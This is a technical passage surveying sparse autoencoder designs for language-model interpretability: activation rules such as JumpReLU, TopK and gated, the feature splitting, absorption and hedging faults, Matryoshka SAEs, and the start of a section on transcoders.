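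Hardly any token has a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, so the method uses tokens that are close. It averages $I_i - \lambda$ over all tokens, counting it as zero for those whose pre-activations fall outside a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold, and divides the result by $\varepsilon$. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside it, while a wide one makes it biased. The researchers chose a width of 0.001, after scaling activations so that their average squared length was 1. The code replaces the zero slope of the jump with an artificial one, a technique called a straight-through estimator.

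The penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder directions are trained on reconstruction error alone, as in the main loss of a TopK SAE.

### One vector under every rule

Suppose the encoder gives six latents the pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.7) on one token. This table shows the coefficients each rule would return.

| Rule | Setting | Coefficients | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
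| ReLU | none | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0) | 5 |
| ReLU, lower offset | subtract 0.5 first | (2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Gated | gates open above 0.5 | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| TopK | k = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| BatchTopK | k = 2, batch of two tokens | (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| JumpReLU | thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | (3.0, 0, 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) | 3 |

For BatchTopK, suppose the other token in the batch has pre-activations (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5). The two tokens share a budget of four latents. The four largest values across both tokens are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

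The ReLU with a lower offset and the gated SAE keep the same three latents, but only the gated SAE preserves their strengths. JumpReLU drops the second latent, at 1.2, and keeps the fourth, at 0.4, because their thresholds differ. A gated SAE with different gates could do the same, but TopK can't because it compares all latents on a single scale.

### A common formula for the three rules

These rules look like separate inventions, but *AbsTopK* derives ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from the same formula. The formula uses a proximal operator, a standard tool in optimisation that takes a vector $u$ and finds the best compromise between staying close to $u$ and keeping a penalty $R$ small:

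$$\mathrm{prox}(u) = \arg\min_{h \ge 0}\; \lVert u - h \rVert_2^2 + R(h)$$

Each choice of penalty gives one of the rules:

- **L1 penalty, $R(h) = \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$.** This is the shrinkage calculation again, applied to each entry separately. The answer is $\max(u_i - \lambda/2,\ 0)$, a ReLU with a lower offset.
- **L0 penalty, $R(h) = \lambda \lVert h \rVert_0$.** Keeping a positive entry at its full value costs $\lambda$, and setting it to zero costs $u_i^2$. It is therefore better to keep the entry when $u_i > \sqrt{\lambda}$, which is JumpReLU with a threshold of $\sqrt{\lambda}$.
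- **A limit of $k$ non-zero entries.** Dropping a positive entry costs $u_i^2$, so the cheapest choice is to keep the $k$ largest, as TopK does.

The paper multiplies the squared distance by ½, so its offset is $\lambda$ and its threshold is $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. The same argument gives BatchTopK if the limit applies to a whole batch instead of one token.

To connect this with SAEs, start from the sparse coding problem of finding the best coefficients for a known dictionary. The proximal gradient method solves it in repeated steps, each of which reduces the reconstruction error and then applies the proximal operator. If the coefficients start at zero, the first step (with a suitable step size) gives

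$$z = \mathrm{prox}\big(D^\top (x - b_D)\big)$$

where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions. Replacing $D^\top$ and the offset with learned values turns this into an SAE encoder. An SAE is therefore a one-step approximation to sparse coding, and choosing its activation function amounts to choosing a sparsity penalty. This explains why the ReLU design shrinks coefficients while the other two don't. It also fits the training of JumpReLU, since $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is where the threshold stopped in the example above.

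We can conclude less from this result about whether an encoder finds the right latents. The proximal operator solves its own small problem exactly, but a single step solves the full sparse coding problem only when the decoder directions are at right angles. In the plane example, JumpReLU and TopK would miss the second feature just as ReLU did. The derivation also assumes one $\lambda$ and therefore one threshold, whereas JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Plain ReLU, with no change of offset, corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, so all its sparsity has to come from the learned weights and offsets.

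### The evidence in the original papers

All four papers made the sparsity-fidelity frontier their main test. The table gives the conditions and the main results.

| Design | Models | Width | L0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | 131,072 on Gemma-7B | up to about 100 on GELU-1L | Better than ReLU at every site, with about half the L0 at many |
| TopK | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | 32,768 and 131,072 on GPT-2 small | 128 when comparing widths | Lower error than ReLU, and about the same as gated at width 32,768 |
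| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | about 20 to 150 in the human test | Better than gated, and equal to or slightly better than TopK |
| BatchTopK | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | 3,072 to 24,576 | 16, 32 and 64 | Mostly better than TopK, mixed against JumpReLU |

The advantage over ReLU is well supported, because different groups found it on different models. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage over ReLU in reconstruction error grew with width. They measured a larger improvement in the model's predictions than in reconstruction error, even though TopK training optimises only reconstruction error.

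The ranking of the newer designs is much less certain. Each group trained its own baselines, and Shi and colleagues point out that comparisons of gated and TopK SAEs differed in how they matched widths, measured accuracy and dealt with dead latents. *Jumping Ahead* also trained every SAE on 8 billion tokens, while Bussmann and colleagues used 1 billion. A JumpReLU threshold is updated only by tokens whose pre-activations fall near it, so the shorter training may have put that design at a disadvantage. *Jumping Ahead* itself describes JumpReLU as a "mild improvement" on existing methods.

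Changing a ReLU SAE after training might provide some of the same advantage as a new design. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then applying a TopK or JumpReLU rule sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought that removing weak coefficients after training might close part of the gap between ReLU and gated SAEs.

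Two of the papers tested interpretability with human raters, and neither found a clear difference between designs. In the gated study, the raters were authors or their colleagues, and all knew how to read SAE latents. They rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. They saw the text on which each latent fired but generally not which SAE it came from. With the answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated latents averaged 0.13 points more than ReLU latents. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26 (the paper calls it a 90% interval in the text and a 95% interval in a caption), and a test of whether gated latents were more interpretable gave p = 0.06. The result slightly favours gated SAEs, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

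In the JumpReLU paper, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs, covering three designs, three layers, three types of activation and three levels of sparsity. The ratings for gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs were similar. With 135 latents per design, the study would probably detect a large difference but could miss a modest one.

Automated tests did find some differences. The JumpReLU researchers asked the language model Gemini Flash to describe a latent from examples, then to predict from the description how strongly the latent fired on each token. They did this for 1,000 latents in each of 154 SAEs. The correlation between predicted and actual values was slightly higher on average for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but it varied far more among latents of the same design than between the two averages. Gemini also made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions,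 so the scores don't show how well the descriptions would work on new text.

Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute, which describes a latent by short token patterns, with wildcards where the exact token doesn't matter. At the same width and a similar L0, the patterns' recall, the share of a latent's firings that they predicted, was over 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. Their precision, the share of predicted firings that were correct, was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU value. This is good evidence that TopK removes many weak, spurious firings. It is weaker evidence about latents that represent complex ideas, which short token patterns can't describe. Gao and colleagues judged that many of the GPT-4 latents' firings did not yet fit a single meaning.

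Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability. They reasonably expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have a possible drawback that doesn't show up in the averages. Both have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE of width 131,072, or fewer than 80. But 70 such latents would account for at least seven of the active latents on an average token, or at least 14% if L0 is 50. The JumpReLU researchers suspected that removing these latents might move the frontier back towards that of gated SAEs. If so, some of the improvement in reconstruction comes from latents that are of little use for interpretation.

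### Tuning, control of L0 and dead latents

The designs also differ in how much tuning they need. TopK and BatchTopK are the easiest to set up because the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$, exactly with TopK and on average with BatchTopK. With ReLU, gated and standard JumpReLU SAEs, the researcher has to try several values of $\lambda$ to find one that gives the desired L0. The right value varies a lot between models. To get an L0 of about 16 from JumpReLU SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.004 on GPT-2 small and 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B.

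They considered this a major drawback of JumpReLU, but *Jumping Ahead* had already offered a remedy. It replaces the penalty with one that grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target:

$$\lambda \left( \frac{\lVert z \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way came close to their targets and were about as accurate as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU still has two additional settings, the initial threshold and the window width $\varepsilon$. The researchers reported that the same values worked well on models of many sizes if they scaled the activations first.

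Gated training takes extra computation because it runs the decoder twice. This adds 50% to each training step but usually less to the total training time, since much of that time goes into producing the activations or reading them from disk. TopK has to find the largest of many thousands of values on every token, in addition to the 10% for its auxiliary loss, although a faster approximate search gave similar results. JumpReLU needs neither a second reconstruction nor a search. *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, which announced the design, presents it as a better version of the gated SAE that needs less computation and should run in existing gated code.

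The evidence on dead latents is contradictory. *Jumping Ahead* found few in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but about 40% of latents died in the original gated SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, even though training periodically reset dead latents. Gao and colleagues also reset dead latents in their ReLU and gated baselines on GPT-2 small, and these had no more dead latents than their TopK SAEs. The training method may matter more than the design. When *Jumping Ahead* changed the gated SAE's penalty to weight each gate value by the length of its decoder direction, the gated SAEs no longer needed resets, and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same.

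## Why do features split or get absorbed, and does the Matryoshka design prevent it?

An SAE can achieve a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity by learning latents that match the model's features less well. In the plane example, a spare latent did this by blending two features. In language models, the same incentive leads wide SAEs to replace general latents with specific ones, and the general latents that remain can fail to fire on some inputs they should cover. The 2025 Matryoshka autoencoder changes the training loss to counter this, but its reconstruction is slightly worse.

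### Feature splitting

Feature splitting happens when several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace one broad latent from a narrower SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text, which represents binary data as ordinary characters. In a wider SAE, they found three latents instead: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 text that encodes ASCII characters.

Some splitting is fairly harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and a researcher might prefer the pair or a single latent, depending on the task. Splitting is a bigger problem if the language model uses the general concept itself. When "punctuation mark" splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks,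 each contains some of the "punctuation" direction, but no latent represents punctuation in general.

These examples don't show whether a wider SAE only divides the same features more finely or also finds new ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete list whose members can't be broken down further. The study cast doubt on completeness with one method and on indivisibility with another.

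### Moving latents between SAEs

The first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information the narrower SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented the latent's information and now counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

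Not every combination could be tested, so latents were sorted by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two directions after scaling each to length one. A latent in the wider SAE counted as novel if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower SAE. On GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE were novel compared with a 768-latent SAE. Adding the novel latents to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the narrower SAE had a similarity of about 0.3.

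Random variation between training runs probably explains little of this, because 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same width. The incompleteness of an SAE of width 768 is less surprising, since GPT-2 small's activations also have 768 dimensions. But the researchers saw the same pattern between two Gemma Scope SAEs of widths 16,384 and 32,768, although they had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4.

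Some of the remaining latents each resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, which suggests that the wider SAE had combined latents as well as split them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can give every combination its own latent and activate only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations over the six real features.

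To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE represented each latent's direction using about four of its own 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". They then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

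The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which supports the idea that latents in wide SAEs are composed of those that narrow SAEs learn. The result is weaker evidence that the language model doesn't represent "Einstein" as a single unit, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions and is trained under the same pressures as any other SAE. A model could also represent Einstein as one feature whose direction lies near those of related features.

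The result still gives reason to doubt that training wider SAEs will eventually produce the right list of features, because wider SAEs were more complete but also contained more combinations. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Why the training loss rewards absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which removes the broad latent. In absorption, the broad latent remains and looks interpretable, but it fails to fire on some cases it should cover because more specific latents fire on them instead.

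Let $p$ be the direction of a parent feature, "starts with S", and $c$ the direction of a child feature, "the word *short*". Suppose that both directions have length one and are at right angles, and that each feature has strength 1 when present. The word "short" always starts with S, so the activation can be $p$ or $p + c$ but never $c$ alone. An SAE with two latents can represent both cases perfectly in two ways:

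| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $p$ and $c$ | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Coefficients on $p$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Coefficients on $p+c$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 on $p+c$ | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on $p+c$ | 2 | 1.41 |

The encoder can easily produce the second code. If the parent latent's encoder direction is $p - c$, its inner product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$, so the latent switches off exactly when the child is present. This absorbing code is better on both measures of sparsity and equal on accuracy, so it has a lower training loss. Absorption lowers the loss here even though there are only two latents for two features, whereas the blended latent in the plane example was an extra one.

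Gradient descent can also reach this solution in small steps. *A is for Absorption* proves this with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's encoder direction is $p - \delta c$, and the child's decoder direction is $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$. The proof lets the decoder directions change length, in which case the L1 cost on $p+c$ falls from 2 to 1. If they must keep a length of one, the cost is

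$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss.

The argument depends on $c$ never appearing without $p$. If it did, the latent along $p + c$ would reconstruct those cases badly. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial test with four features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, while the latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct.

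Absorption was partial when the relationship was weakened so that the child feature appeared without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone but only 0.67 when both were present. Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, at a budget of two latents per input, did not prevent absorption either, because a latent saved on one feature can be used to reconstruct another.

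### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in a real language model, one needs a general feature whose correct value is known for every input. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, to serve as a reference. The test then works as follows:

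1. Find the latent that best detects the letter. Add further latents as long as each raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. More than one latent for a letter counts as splitting.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each such word, estimate how much deleting each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
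4. Count a case of absorption if the most influential latent leads the next one by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

One Gemma Scope SAE of width 16,384 had a latent that detected words starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Deleting the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. This is good evidence that the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" latent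 instead of the "starts with S" latent.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with width and sparsity. Raising L0, the number of active latents, did not simply fix the problem, because the latents that tracked a word's first letter then fired on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones. No SAE latent identified first letters as well as the linear probe did.

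Absorption also makes latents less reliable for controlling a model. Switching off the latent for a word's real first letter and switching on the latent for another letter changed some words completely but left others unaffected. The edits worked better at width 16,384 than at 65,536.

The absorption rate probably underestimates how often absorption occurs. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also works only in the first 18 layers of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has already copied the spelling information to the position where it answers. SAEBench uses a variation of the test and adds a separate score for partial absorption. All these scores concern spelling, so they provide little evidence about how often absorption affects features such as deception, where a latent that fails to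 fire for no apparent reason would matter more.

A 2026 paper uses the word "absorption" for a different fault. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study when an SAE keeps only a parent direction, such as "fruit", and loses the children "apple" and "pear". Suppose $k$ children are active together, and each consists of the parent direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ in sparsity penalty, while one parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

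$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The first-letter test checks for gaps in the general latent, whereas this formula predicts the loss of the specific latents, so results from the two lines of work aren't interchangeable.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but narrow SAEs have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has no latent for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents of correlated features.

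Take the same parent and child, but allow only one latent. Suppose the activation is $p$ on 30% of inputs, $p + c$ on 10%, and zero otherwise. A latent that points along $p$ misses $c$ completely, so its average squared error is 0.10. Now tilt the latent towards $c$ by an angle $\theta$, in both the encoder and the decoder. The average error becomes

$$0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1\,(1 + \sin 2\theta)$$

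The error is smallest, at 0.07, when the tilt is about 17 degrees. The tilted latent represents $p$ slightly worse and $p+c$ much better, so reconstruction improves while the latent becomes a mixture of $p$ and $c$. In the paper's experiments, raising the L1 penalty did not correct this, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the untilted one.

Hedging needs only a correlation between features, which makes it potentially much more common than absorption. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. The two faults differ in several ways:

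| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the incentive | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relationship required | One feature implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder acquires gaps, decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder both become mixtures |
| Effect of greater width | Worse | Better |

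Based on the last two rows, the researchers devised a way to measure hedging in real SAEs. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, and they also continued training the original for the same number of tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents now represent, their decoder directions should lose those parts. The hedging degree measures how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the corresponding movement for 64 random directions.

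On Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, a newly added latent fired on links to CSS files. The old latent that changed most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links. This example fits the theory well, but the hedging degree has no natural scale, so we can't use it to judge how much a given amount of hedging harms interpretation.

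### Setting L0 too low

Allowing too few latents to be active has a similar effect to having too few latents overall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE whose latents mixed features had a lower error than the correct SAE when 11 features were active on average. They also tested a smaller case with five features, two of which were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative, those latents picked up negative amounts of it instead.

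They also prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, because there is always a small change that mixes the latents and lowers the error. A better starting point or longer training therefore can't solve the problem.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but the damage was less widespread. In the larger test, which had 50 features with 11 active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training found the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

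Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so the researchers propose an indirect check. Latents that mix features share components, so their decoder directions should overlap more. The check therefore computes the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions and finds the L0 at which it is lowest. In the artificial data, the minimum fell at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 the method selected matched the peak in sparse probing, and the researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

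The agreement with sparse probing is encouraging because the two measurements are quite different. But the idea of one correct L0 assumes that activations are sums of a definite set of features, and the number of active features may vary a lot between tokens.

### The Matryoshka loss

Changing the width or L0 does not remove all these faults, so a fix probably has to change the training loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

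Choose increasing sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full width. The reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, which the researchers call a prefix, is

$$\hat{x}_m = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i + b_D$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The loss adds up the errors of all the prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_j} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

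The last term is the auxiliary loss that TopK training uses for dead latents. In the main experiments, the SAE had 65,536 latents, and BatchTopK chose which were active. The prefixes were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training pushes them towards features that are useful on many inputs. The latents after the first 30,720 contribute only to the full reconstruction, so they can specialise.

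In the parent-child example, suppose the first prefix contains only the parent latent and the second contains both. On the activation $p + c$, the two codes now have different errors:

| | First prefix error | Second prefix error | Total error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With separate latents, the first prefix outputs $p$ and misses only $c$. With absorption, the parent latent is inactive, so the first prefix outputs nothing and misses both. If each active latent in the full code adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the total loss is $1 + 2\lambda$ with separate latents and $2 + \lambda$ with absorption. Separate latents therefore give a lower loss when $\lambda$ is below 1, whereas in an ordinary SAE absorption gives a lower loss for any positive $\lambda$.

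The same calculation shows that a strong enough sparsity penalty still favors absorption, and that the protection disappears if the parent and child latents are in the same group, because then every prefix contains either both or neither. A first group of 2,048 latents can hold many such pairs. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the prefix sizes at random during training, which would separate any given pair some of the time. On their metrics, this did about as well as fixed sizes or slightly worse.

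### The original evidence

In a clear example from a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general latent for female names that still fired on both names.

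On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared Matryoshka with six other designs at layer 12, using the same data and settings. At an L0 of 40, the results against BatchTopK were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

The fall in absorption is far too large to be noise, and it held across sparsity levels. Matryoshka latents also seemed less likely to be combinations of features. In a separate comparison at a width of 36,864, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in Matryoshka's decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. Automated interpretability scores were about the same for both designs. Matryoshka also did well on several other SAEBench tests, although the first-letter task most directly measures the problem its loss was meant to fix.

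Matryoshka SAEs have a slightly worse tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity, the standard by which researchers judged the 2024 designs. This is expected if absorption was improving the scores of ordinary SAEs. The effect on the language model's predictions was smaller than the explained variance suggests, and at higher L0 the loss rose about as much as with other designs. Training took about 50% longer with five prefixes.

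Stronger nesting reduces absorption but recovers less of the model's loss. With three groups instead of five, the SAE recovered more of the loss but had more absorption. Ten groups reduced absorption slightly further than five but scored much worse on loss recovered and automated interpretability. Weighting each prefix's error in proportion to the number of latents it added brought the rise in loss close to that of BatchTopK, but also increased absorption.

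On models trained to play board games, where researchers can define the relevant features in advance, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses a large share of them. That is a reasonable explanation for the worse results at high L0, but not for the lack of advantage at low L0.

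### Hedging inside the nested levels

The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, so training pushes it to hedge in the same way. In the parent-child example, the parent latent must reconstruct $p + c$ alone in the first prefix. It can reduce the reconstruction error by tilting towards $c$, just as the single latent did. The second prefix has a latent for $c$, so its error term pushes against the tilt. Training minimises the sum of both errors, which leaves the parent latent partly tilted towards $c$.

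*Feature Hedging* describes the Matryoshka design as trading absorption for hedging. For a parent and child feature, absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder direction, and hedging adds a positive amount. The paper proposes a variant that multiplies each prefix's loss by a weight $\beta_m$, so that the two effects might cancel. With one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave nearly perfect latents. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all three. The best one left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

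The researchers trained five-level SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. Compared with equal weights, this reduced splitting and improved two other SAEBench scores, while absorption stayed low. A third score, which should measure much the same thing as one of those two, was better when the smaller levels had more weight, and the researchers could not explain why.

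In the original paper, reducing the weight of the smaller prefixes made absorption worse. These results probably differ because they come from a milder reduction. A factor of 0.75 per level leaves the smallest of five prefixes with 32% of the weight of the largest. With the original paper's prefix sizes, weighting by the number of added latents would leave the smallest prefix with about 6%, which is much closer to an ordinary SAE.

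### Do the nested latents form real hierarchies?

*Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that the Matryoshka SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 cover models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so the design's remaining faults now affect many users. One fault is that the order of the latents doesn't show which are parents and which are children, so a latent for "Lily" in a later group could belong under any of the earlier latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out this fault in Matryoshka SAEs and other earlier hierarchical designs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

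Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested the structure more directly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, using SAEs trained on image models. They linked two latents as parent and child when the parent was usually active on images that activated the child. They checked whether parents were more general than their children and how the strengths of the two were related.

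The nested dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues did poorly on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Their hierarchies were almost entirely two levels deep, with an average of only 2 latents at the third level or below, compared with 80 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Parents were more general than their children only to the extent expected by chance. Another Matryoshka design nests levels of sparsity instead of widths, so the SAE must reconstruct the image from its few strongest latents and again from larger sets. It placed 1,147 latents at the third level or below, and its parents were active together with their children more often.

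Both Matryoshka designs reduced absorption in which the parent latent doesn't fire at all, but a milder form remained, in which the parent still fires, but more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It resembles the partial absorption seen in the artificial tests of 2024. An absorption rate that counts only latents that don't fire misses it, so Matryoshka's score of 0.05 on the first-letter task may overstate how completely the design prevents absorption.

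The study covers only image data, so its findings may not apply to SAEs for language. The researchers also inferred the links from the SAEs' activations after training, so a different method might find better hierarchies in the same latents. Their expectation that a parent should usually be at least as active as its child is also debatable. As they note, a picture can show an egg very clearly while leaving some doubt about whether a chicken laid it.

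## What do transcoders and crosscoders do, and how can they be ranked?

The designs described so far all reconstruct the activation they take as input. Transcoders and crosscoders keep the encoder, sparse latents and decoder, but change the target. A transcoder predicts a layer's output, and a crosscoder reconstructs activations from several layers or several models at once. Researchers can use them to answer questions that they can't answer with an ordinary SAE, but the reconstruction scores of transcoders and crosscoders aren't directly comparable with an SAE's.

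### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

SAEs can show that one latent is active before an MLP and another after it, but not how the MLP got from the first to the second. A transcoder stands in for the MLP itself. If $x$ is the MLP's input and $y$ its output, then

$$z = \sigma(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

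where $\sigma$ is any of the rules from 2024, such as TopK (which needs no penalty) or JumpReLU.

The benefit is that connections between layers become easy to read. Suppose latent $i$ in an early layer has decoder direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer has encoder direction $e_j$. If we hold the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of $i$ on the pre-activation of $j$ is

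$$z_i \, (e_j \cdot d_i)$$

The inner product is the same for every input, so the weights show which latents can influence which. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used this property in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to trace computations through a model. Researchers usually draw the result as an attribution graph from the prompt tokens through active latents to the predicted token.

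A transcoder with 32 active latents is, close to any given input, a linear map whose output can vary in at most 32 directions. A real MLP can respond in many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a second path to make up for this. Their skip transcoder computes

$$\hat{y} = W_D\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_E x + b_E) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_D$$

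so that $W_{\text{skip}}$ can handle whatever part of the MLP is the same linear function on every input, and the latents can handle the rest.

A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent that reads from one layer write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer $l$,

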